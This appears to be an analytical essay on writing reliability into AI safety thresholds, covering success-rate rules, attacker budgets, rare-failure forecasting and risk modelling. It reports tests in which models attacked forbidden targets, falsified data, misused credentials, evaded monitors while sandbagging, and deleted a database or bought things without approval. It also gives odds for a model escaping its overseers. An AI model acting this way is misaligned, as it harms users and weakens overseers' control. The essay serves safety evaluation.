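A novice wouldn't need to recognize wrong answers if the model reliably flagged them. Suppose the model that answers each of ten questions correctly half the time flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones as doubtful. The answers it doesn't flag are then right 82% of the time. A novice who acts only on those, and asks again whenever an answer is flagged, has a 13% chance of getting all ten right, compared with 0.1% without the flags, even though the model's overall accuracy is the same.

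Calibration in the usual sense is not enough to help a novice choose among a model's answers. A model that reports 50% confidence in every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores give the novice no reason to pick one answer over another.

Current models are poor at flagging their own errors in biology. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 presented optimistic plans, dismissed real obstacles and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. It readily revised its plans when users challenged it, but a novice wouldn't know what to challenge. The science fellows, however, reported that the model pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. Anthropic also warns that the flaws may be worse in the version its testers used, which the company had trained not to refuse. If so, the tests understate how dependable the same model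 would be for someone who got past its safeguards.

A threshold based on accuracy would miss an improvement in a model's ability to flag its own wrong answers. OpenAI's reported scores on its four tests count right answers, so they wouldn't change if a model learned to do this. Developers have good reason to teach models this skill, because honest scientists need it too. A developer that relies on wrong answers misleading novices should therefore measure how often novices act on wrong advice, and measure it again whenever a model's confidence becomes more informative.

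Even if a model's confidence were more accurate, the novice would still have to do the practical work. A model can assess only what its user describes or shows, and a beginner may not mention the detail that matters. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image.

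## Harm from a model's own actions

A model acting as an agent can cause harm that nobody asked for, and greater reliability can make such harm more or less likely. A model that takes over AI research is more dangerous the more consistently it succeeds. Misconduct can do great damage even if it is rare. Accidents, such as a deleted database, usually become less likely as the model gets more reliable.

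### Automated AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds for automated research mostly in terms of sustained work, such as replacing a company's researchers or keeping up a faster pace for months. An agent that runs for weeks without help makes many decisions that nobody reviews. If it draws 200 conclusions a week and 1% of them are wrong without anyone noticing, it adds two false results a week to the work that later experiments build on.

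A model that does excellent work only occasionally can still speed up research when a program can check the results. For example, OpenAI tests whether models can write faster kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. Software can check whether a kernel is correct and measure how fast it runs, and a company can reuse a good one many times. If a model finds a better kernel in one attempt out of 50, the other 49 waste only computing time.

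This works less well when checking is expensive. If testing each idea takes a $1 million training run and one idea in 50 improves the model, each improvement costs $50 million on average. Doubling the share of good ideas would save $25 million per improvement.

In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how well 20 models choose experiments on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, though their final scores show no such acceleration. The human baseline is also small,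 with 24 experts spread over eight tasks.

Models seem weaker at deciding which problems are worth working on, a skill TasteVal doesn't test. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals at a time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree with them on an estimated 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The research organization Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers.

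AI could still speed up research a great deal without good judgement. Suppose software can check half of all research work, and AI does that half ten times as fast while the other half takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 55% as long, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. METR (2026) made a related criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, saying that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

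In November, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR mainly found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. The range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

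The central estimate is close to the doubling of research pace that would meet Anthropic's threshold. If it is right, AI is already speeding up research considerably, even though models remain poor at some kinds of judgement. That suggests doing work with checkable results has so far mattered more than running a whole research programme reliably. A threshold met only when models can reliably replace researchers would therefore miss much of the acceleration.

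### Rare misconduct over many runs

A model can also act against the wishes of its developer or user, for instance by attacking a system outside its task or lying about its work. If one such act could be catastrophic, the developer needs the model to behave well in every run. The relevant measure is then pass^k, the probability that the model behaves well in all k runs, where k is the total number of runs after release.

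Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, and people run it a million times. They should expect about ten incidents, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

A test of 10,000 runs would have a 90% chance of finding no incidents. To bring the chance of at least one incident in a million runs below 1%, the developer would need an incident rate below about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take about 300 million runs without an incident.

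Replaying real conversations can make tests more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between users and older OpenAI models, removed the final response and had a new model write another. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

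The method was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. It predicted that 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations the model would use a browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. They also acknowledge a limit that better engineering won't remove, which is that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

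### Forecasts from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, whereas testers usually record only whether the model's answer was harmful. For a specific answer, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of that answer, without waiting for the model to produce it.

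The few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for much of the risk, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain more extreme ones. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−log p(n) = c·n⁻ᵇ

where c and b are positive constants. They estimated the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and used the formula to predict what a larger set of queries would contain. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks −log p(n) by the same factor. The invented example below uses logarithms to base 10.

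| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above | −log p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.7 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 1.8 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 1.2 | Forecast |

In a test of 1,000 queries, even the query most likely to produce a harmful answer would almost never do so, but among a million queries, the worst would produce one about once in 15 tries.

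To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

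Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, so the average absolute error was still below two percentage points. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

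The researchers also forecast whether a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that give a model its role. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 when no prompt in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

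These results support forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from thousands of queries to billions means extrapolating much further. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt and users find new applications.

Newer methods try to measure rare events more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and correcting for the difference in how likely the two versions are to give each answer. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of one. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance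 of containing a harmful answer.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, testers can find the worst 10% of a model's responses, then the worst 10% among similar cases, and after four such steps they reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The method needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it. But Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts artificially and warn that the results are suited to comparing models, not to predicting how often something will happen in real use.

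### Clean results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why good behavior in one setting is weak evidence about behavior in others. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test covered only two planted services during unusually hard challenges.

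AISI found misconduct in a similar situation, when it gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. At the lower rate, a thousand runs would have a 98% chance of including at least one attack. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour against real targets could differ.

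The number of runs matters too. In a test by Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates models for deception, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misconduct, such as using a secret credential without permission, compared with 73 for Sol. Although Astra's rate was about half of Sol's, the chance of at least one serious incident in 10,000 tasks would still be 99.8%. The monitor found no cases in the most severe category, misconduct as part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound, such cases could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

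Conduct is harder to test than ability because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of traditional tests and real conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of the tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

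Sometimes an attacker causes the misconduct through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email to redirect an agent that reads it. Using attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, testers estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

That improvement is large, but a persistent attacker could make many more than 15 attempts. If every scenario were equally difficult, an 8.5% chance of a successful attack over 15 attempts would rise to 45% over 100, though the true increase is probably smaller. Developers need to know the success rate over the most attempts an attacker could plausibly make.

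### A model that works against its overseers

One reassuring argument is that a model working against its overseers would have to avoid notice every time. A long plan would involve many suspicious acts, and catching just one would let the overseers shut the model down and examine its earlier work. On this view, which the wording of OpenAI's second loss-of-control tier suggests, a model is dangerous only if it can reliably evade detection.

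But one unnoticed success may be enough if it does permanent damage or weakens the oversight that would catch later acts. The risk then depends on how likely the model is to succeed before it is caught. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 50% chance of getting the model caught and stopped, a model that keeps trying will succeed before it is caught 2% of the time. If the chance of getting caught falls to 2%, that rises to 33%, even though the model is no better at the harmful task itself.

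How often overseers catch misconduct depends strongly on what the model does. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a coding test and hide this, the first layer of production monitoring flagged only 2.1% of cases. These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed, and provide little evidence about what it would choose to do. Still, they suggest that the first argument holds better for conspicuous acts than for work that could pass for an honest mistake.

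### Accidents

A model can cause an accident without an attacker or harmful aims of its own. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's approval.

OpenAI tests for such accidents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. It runs the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome.

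| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

OpenAI made the tasks tricky on purpose, so these rates are probably much higher than in normal use. The confirmation policy reduced Sol's unauthorized transactions almost to the level that Astra reached without it. Developers can therefore prevent many accidents by requiring approval for risky steps, even if the model doesn't improve.

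Greater skill won't prevent every accident. OpenAI attributes most misconduct in coding to models being too eager to finish a task and reading their instructions too loosely. In another test, Sol looked for a way around barriers such as an "access denied" message in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. A more skilful model that is just as eager could get past more barriers.

Measures of accident risk also need realistic estimates of damage. Rabanser and colleagues give the most severe rule violations a weight of 1 and the least severe a weight of 0.25. An agent that does severe harm in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that does minor harm in 4%. These weights treat severe harm as only four times as bad as minor harm, but losing a company's database can cost thousands of times as much as sending one wrong payment.

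A single reliability score cannot measure the risk of both accidents and misuse, because a more reliable model causes fewer accidents but is more useful to attackers. Suppose a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, and one failure in 20 does damage. The expected number of accidents in 1,000 ordinary steps falls from five to 0.5. For an attacker who needs ten steps in a row to succeed, the chance of success rises from 35% to 90%. If safeguards were required only above a certain reliability score, they would not cover the model that causes more accidents. If they were required only below that score, they would not cover the model that is more useful to attackers. Developers need to measure success on dangerous tasks separately from damage during ordinary ones.

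A model can cause more accidents even as it becomes more reliable. If it becomes ten times less likely to cause an accident in each task, but people give it twenty times as many tasks, the expected number of accidents doubles. People may also stop checking a model that rarely fails, so its remaining mistakes could do more damage before anyone notices them.

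## Ways to write reliability into a threshold

A developer that wants a threshold to reflect reliability has to pick a number and say what it measures. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reported that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Four rules cover the main options, with 10% as an illustrative figure:

- **Any success.** The developer must have safeguards in place once the model has completed a listed dangerous task and an expert has confirmed that the success was real.
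- **Minimum rate.** The developer must have safeguards in place once the model succeeds in at least 10% of its attempts at a listed task.
- **Attacker's budget.** The developer must have safeguards in place once the model raises a specified attacker's chance of success by at least ten percentage points. The rule states how much money and time the attacker has and how many failures they can afford.
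- **Two stages.** The developer must start building safeguards after the first confirmed success and have them in place once the success rate reaches 10%.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument about which rule to use. They propose minimum thresholds for the whole industry. A model reaches the lowest cyber threshold if it fully completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, at least once, with 100 million tokens per attempt. They prefer this to a cut-off such as a 5% success rate because no model had completed the network before 2026, and because a developer would have to defend choosing 5% over 4% or 6%.

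Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, to guard against a single lucky result. But with their method, one success is always enough to meet this requirement. For example, one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at 0.25%. Their proposal is therefore the any-success rule with a fixed setup and number of attempts.

The other rules have partial precedents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of Magic, which builds coding models. If a Magic model solves more than 50% of the problems in a programming test on the first attempt, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Magic's cyber threshold is a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, and that OpenAI's 2023 draft used a doubling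 of productivity, which OpenAI later dropped. The closest precedent for the two-stage rule is METR's template, which has thresholds for general ability and "pre-hazard" ability below the one for hazardous ability.

Magic's cost threshold, like Anthropic's for automated research, implies a success rate but doesn't specify one. If a specialist charges $10,000 for an exploit, a tenfold cost reduction brings that to $1,000 per successful exploit. A model that costs $50 per attempt meets that threshold if it succeeds 5% of the time.

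### The four rules applied to three models

The table shows whether each rule would require safeguards for three hypothetical models. The first finds a working exploit in 2% of attempts, at $50 per attempt. The second gives a novice correct laboratory advice half the time. The third misbehaves once in 100,000 runs.

| Rule | Exploit model | Advice model | Misconduct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | Yes, if testers see one (18% chance in 10 attempts, 87% in 100) | Yes, almost at once | Probably not (10% chance of an incident in 10,000 test runs) |
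| Minimum rate of 10% | No | Yes if an attempt is one question, no if it is a ten-question project | No |
| Attacker's budget | Yes for a private search costing $300, no if the attacker can afford only one failure | No for one novice, yes for 1,000 novices | Yes, if the "budget" is a million runs |
| Two stages | Preparation only, if testers see a success | Yes at once, if an attempt is one question | Probably neither stage |

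The minimum-rate rule gives the wrong answer for the exploit model. An attacker who can search in private has an 11% chance of finding an exploit in six attempts, which cost $300, and a 64% chance if they spend $2,500. Under the two-stage rule, the developer would be preparing safeguards when attackers could already use the model. An attacker who loses access after the second failure has only a 4% chance, so the budget rule requires safeguards against the first attacker but not the second. A developer that can't control which of them uses the model has to plan for the more dangerous one.

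For the advice model, the result of the minimum-rate rule depends on what counts as an attempt. The model easily meets the minimum rate on single questions, but a novice who needs ten correct answers in a row has only a 0.1% chance of getting them. If 1,000 novices each try one project, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten correct answers. The budget rule therefore has to state the number of attackers as well as their resources, and compare what they could do with and without the model.

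The misconduct model has no attacker, so it uses the number of runs after release in place of an attacker's budget. Over a million runs, misconduct is almost certain to occur. Whether that matters depends on the harm the misconduct could do. A 10% limit on the chance of an incident is far too high for sabotage that could lead to catastrophe, but needlessly low if the AI only wastes a few cents of computing time.

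### Turning a budget into a success rate

The budget rule fits the danger best but is the hardest to test. Developers can get around this by using the attacker's budget to work out a minimum rate for each task in advance. If the attacker can make k independent attempts, and the developer will accept a probability P of at least one success, the cut-off for a single attempt is

c = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)

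| Situation | Attempts | Accepted chance of any success | Cut-off per attempt | Runs without a success needed to show the model is below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that ends at the first failure | 1 | 10% | 10% | 29 |
| A private search with $2,500 | 50 | 10% | 0.2% | 1,422 |
| Catastrophic misconduct in deployment | 1 million | 1% | 1 in 100 million | About 300 million |

These cut-offs differ by a factor of ten million, so no single success rate could work for every threshold. A developer can publish a cut-off for each task, along with the assumed budget, so that testers only have to measure the model's success rate.

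The formula assumes that attackers don't learn from their failures. *COGNITION* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. The paper limits the formula to attempts that all use the same method, and separately measures how well models do when they remember earlier attempts and know whether each one passed. Tests of dangerous tasks need both kinds of attempt, since a real attacker will change an approach that isn't working.

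### Whether testers can run enough attempts

An obvious objection to any rule based on a success rate is that it requires too many test runs. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding, testers need about 28 failures in a row for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with $2,500, that costs about $71,000 per task, which a large AI company can easily afford. For an attacker with $1 million, it costs $28 million per task. Hundreds of laboratory trials would be impractical on almost any budget.

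Testing each step separately can give a more precise estimate of a model's success rate on the whole task. If the exploit model's task has ten steps, each with a 68% chance of success, testing every step 100 times takes about as much work as 100 complete attempts. The complete attempts would produce about two successes, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%. The step tests would narrow this range to roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. This works only if testers know what the steps are and the chance of success at each one doesn't depend on how the model completed the earlier ones.

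A developer that can't afford enough runs can still apply the safeguards. It needs the runs only if it wants to show that the safeguards are unnecessary.

### Sandbagging and rules chosen after the results

A model that underperforms on purpose can stay below a minimum-rate threshold more easily than an any-success threshold, where it has to fail every time. If the cut-off is 10%, a model that could succeed in 12% of attempts has to spoil only a quarter of its successes to score 9%, and nobody looking at the scores would notice. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that developers may increasingly have to consider abilities that undermine the tests.

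Testers can retrain the model on correct examples, read the records of its failures and count any score near the cut-off as crossing it. The objection is also weaker when the cut-off is lower, because a capable model would have to fail almost every time to stay below 0.2%, much as it would under the any-success rule.

Developers can also manipulate the result, for example by choosing the metric after they see the scores. A company could report GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Irregular's long attack scenarios as six of ten solved or as a 27% success rate, whichever suited it.

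A developer can also manipulate the any-success rule by making fewer attempts. The exploit model would pass a five-attempt test 90% of the time. Anterola and colleagues would therefore fix the number of attempts, the token budget and the software in advance. They note that a threshold without a stated computing budget becomes more permissive as attackers spend more.

### Sudden jumps between models

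The two-stage rule works only if a model succeeds occasionally before that model or a later one succeeds often. Many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, similarly assume that evaluators will see early signs before a dangerous ability appears, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

On The Last Ones, a two-stage rule with a 10% cut-off would have required preparation and finished safeguards at the same time, because the first models to complete the network did so in at least a fifth of their attempts. But partial progress gave an earlier warning. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16, though neither ever completed the network. A rule that required preparation once a model averaged half the steps would have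 given about two months' notice.

If a model jumps past the first stage, the public can still be protected, because the developer can't release the model until the safeguards are ready. This delays the release. The remaining danger is inside the company, where staff may already be using the model and thieves may be trying to steal it.

### Thresholds on risk itself

Developers could also set a limit on the risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The success rate is then one input among several. For harms that add up, such as theft, the simplest version is

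expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success

Suppose 200 attackers each make 50 attempts a year with the exploit model, and each success does $100,000 of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Halving either the success rate or the number of attackers would halve the expected harm.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds address what society cares about and let people compare different dangers. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. They criticize companies for considering mostly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict. The same criticism applies to the any-success rule.

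The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks well. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites the lack of historical data and the possibility of new kinds of failure. A company also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Existing limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year across industries and countries.

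Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Calculating a success rate from an attacker's budget applies the same approach on a small scale.

### How far risk models depend on guesses

The most detailed attempt to estimate such risks is the work on cyberattacks by Murray and colleagues, many of them at the research organization SaferAI. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they used past incidents and expert advice to estimate the yearly damage without AI, then asked how AI would change each of the four factors in the formula for expected harm.

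The estimates of AI's effect depend on the hardest task a model can complete in a single try on one of two hacking tests. Experts estimate how that ability would affect each part of an attack, and a computer combines thousands of random draws from their estimates. In principle, the result is a statement such as "a model that scores above X will probably cause more than $1 billion of damage a year". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that such numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong than a claim that risk will rise "significantly".

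In the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to how they made the estimates. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, while a language model playing five invented experts assessed all nine. On the scenario that both assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

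The risk model barely accounts for reliability at the point where testers could measure it. An AI model that solves the hardest task on one lucky try produces the same input as one that solves it every time. The chance that an attack succeeds does matter later in the calculation, but experts estimate it by judgement. Replacing the single try with a measured success rate would be a fairly easy improvement, though experts would still have to judge what that rate means against real defences.

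Anterola and colleagues built a similar model and found that public access to an AI able to complete The Last Ones could add far more than $1 billion a year to cybercrime losses. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' use of it to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. That figure assumes worldwide losses of $500 billion a year. Changing only that estimate across its 90% confidence interval, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, lowers the required level from about 7.5% to 0.75%. The authors chose the other values and call them illustrative. Their cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar estimates, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number.

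### The comparison with safety engineering

Other industries have worked with numerical limits on failure for decades. US aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues also cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety equipment. For equipment that acts only when needed, SIL 4 requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 10,000, not the one in 100,000 they give.

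The comparison is most useful for misconduct and accidents, because people want the model to work and its failures do the harm. Even there, the number of failures depends on how often the system is used. If a chemical plant needs its emergency shutdown once a year, and the shutdown fails once in 100,000 uses, the plant can expect one failure in 100,000 years. The misconduct model has the same failure rate but would misbehave about ten times in a million runs, and a popular service could reach a million runs in a day. A limit for AI should therefore apply to a period of time or a whole deployment. In the British nuclear industry, for example, limits on the risk of death are per plant per year.

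Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts and backups, because checking it directly would take a billion hours of flight. A developer could do something similar with a model and its monitor. If the model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs and the monitor misses one case of misconduct in 1,000, misconduct would go unnoticed in one run in 100 million. But this calculation requires the two failures to be independent, and a model that hides its misconduct is more likely to misbehave in the ways the monitor misses.

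The comparison with aviation doesn't work for misuse. The aviation target limits the failures of a machine that everyone aboard wants to work, whereas an attacker's failures protect the victims. A model that wrote exploits as reliably as an airliner flies would be extremely dangerous. A limit on misuse would have to cover the attacks that succeed despite the developer's safeguards. Those are hard to predict because attackers look for weak points and change their methods. As Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out, risk management in industries such as aviation deals mainly with unintentional failures.

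### What outside groups recommend

The Princeton group recommends considering measures of reliability in deployment decisions. For example, an organization could require a minimum level of consistency before moving an agent from a trial into regular use, and a higher level for agents that work without human review. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written for the US standards agency, compares this to the certification of aircraft.

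These recommendations set a minimum that a useful agent must reach. For a misuse threshold, by contrast, more reliable success at a dangerous task calls for more protection. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study, so their advice doesn't settle how to write a misuse threshold. They also warn that developers could game the scores, and that an agent can be consistent while pursuing the wrong goals.

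The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two thresholds in sequence. A model first crosses a capability threshold, and the developer then decides whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable. The Forum doesn't propose a success rate for either step. Amazon, another member, mentions reliability in the second step. It says its safeguards should work by, for example, "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". That standard could suit a long project that needs many correct answers, but it is too weak for an exploit, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards once may have everything they need.

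METR's template is closer to the any-success rule, because a developer can rule out a danger only by finding a necessary task that the model can't do. The closest support for the budget rule comes from *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It recommends measuring how much a model changes the speed, scale, reliability and concealment of an attack by a particular kind of attacker. Tests would compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without the model. The essay doesn't specify how large a change should count.

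### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders can check a rule based on success rates only if they know how the developer arrived at them. A developer would have to publish:

- the tasks, the cut-off and the planned number of runs, with proof that it fixed them before testing
- the number of runs and successes on each task, including any runs it left out and why
- the model's tools, token limit and cost per run, and how testers scored refusals
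- the assumed attackers' number, money, time and tolerance for failure
- how testers confirmed successes, and how often the model reported a success that wasn't real

The results for each task matter most, because readers can use them to estimate the average, pass@k and pass^k, and to check whether another reasonable rule would have changed the decision. OpenAI already reports the number of runs per task for some of its tests, but an overall score doesn't show how the successes were spread across tasks.

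In its comment to the standards agency, Princeton University asks for the variation between runs on each task, the worst outcomes and transcripts of what the agent did. It also advises against presenting a single run as proof of a reliable ability. Publishing transcripts makes sense for customer service tasks, but not when the transcripts contain a working exploit or a plan for growing a virus. For dangerous tasks, developers could publish the counts under neutral labels such as "task 14" and show the transcripts only to independent evaluators.
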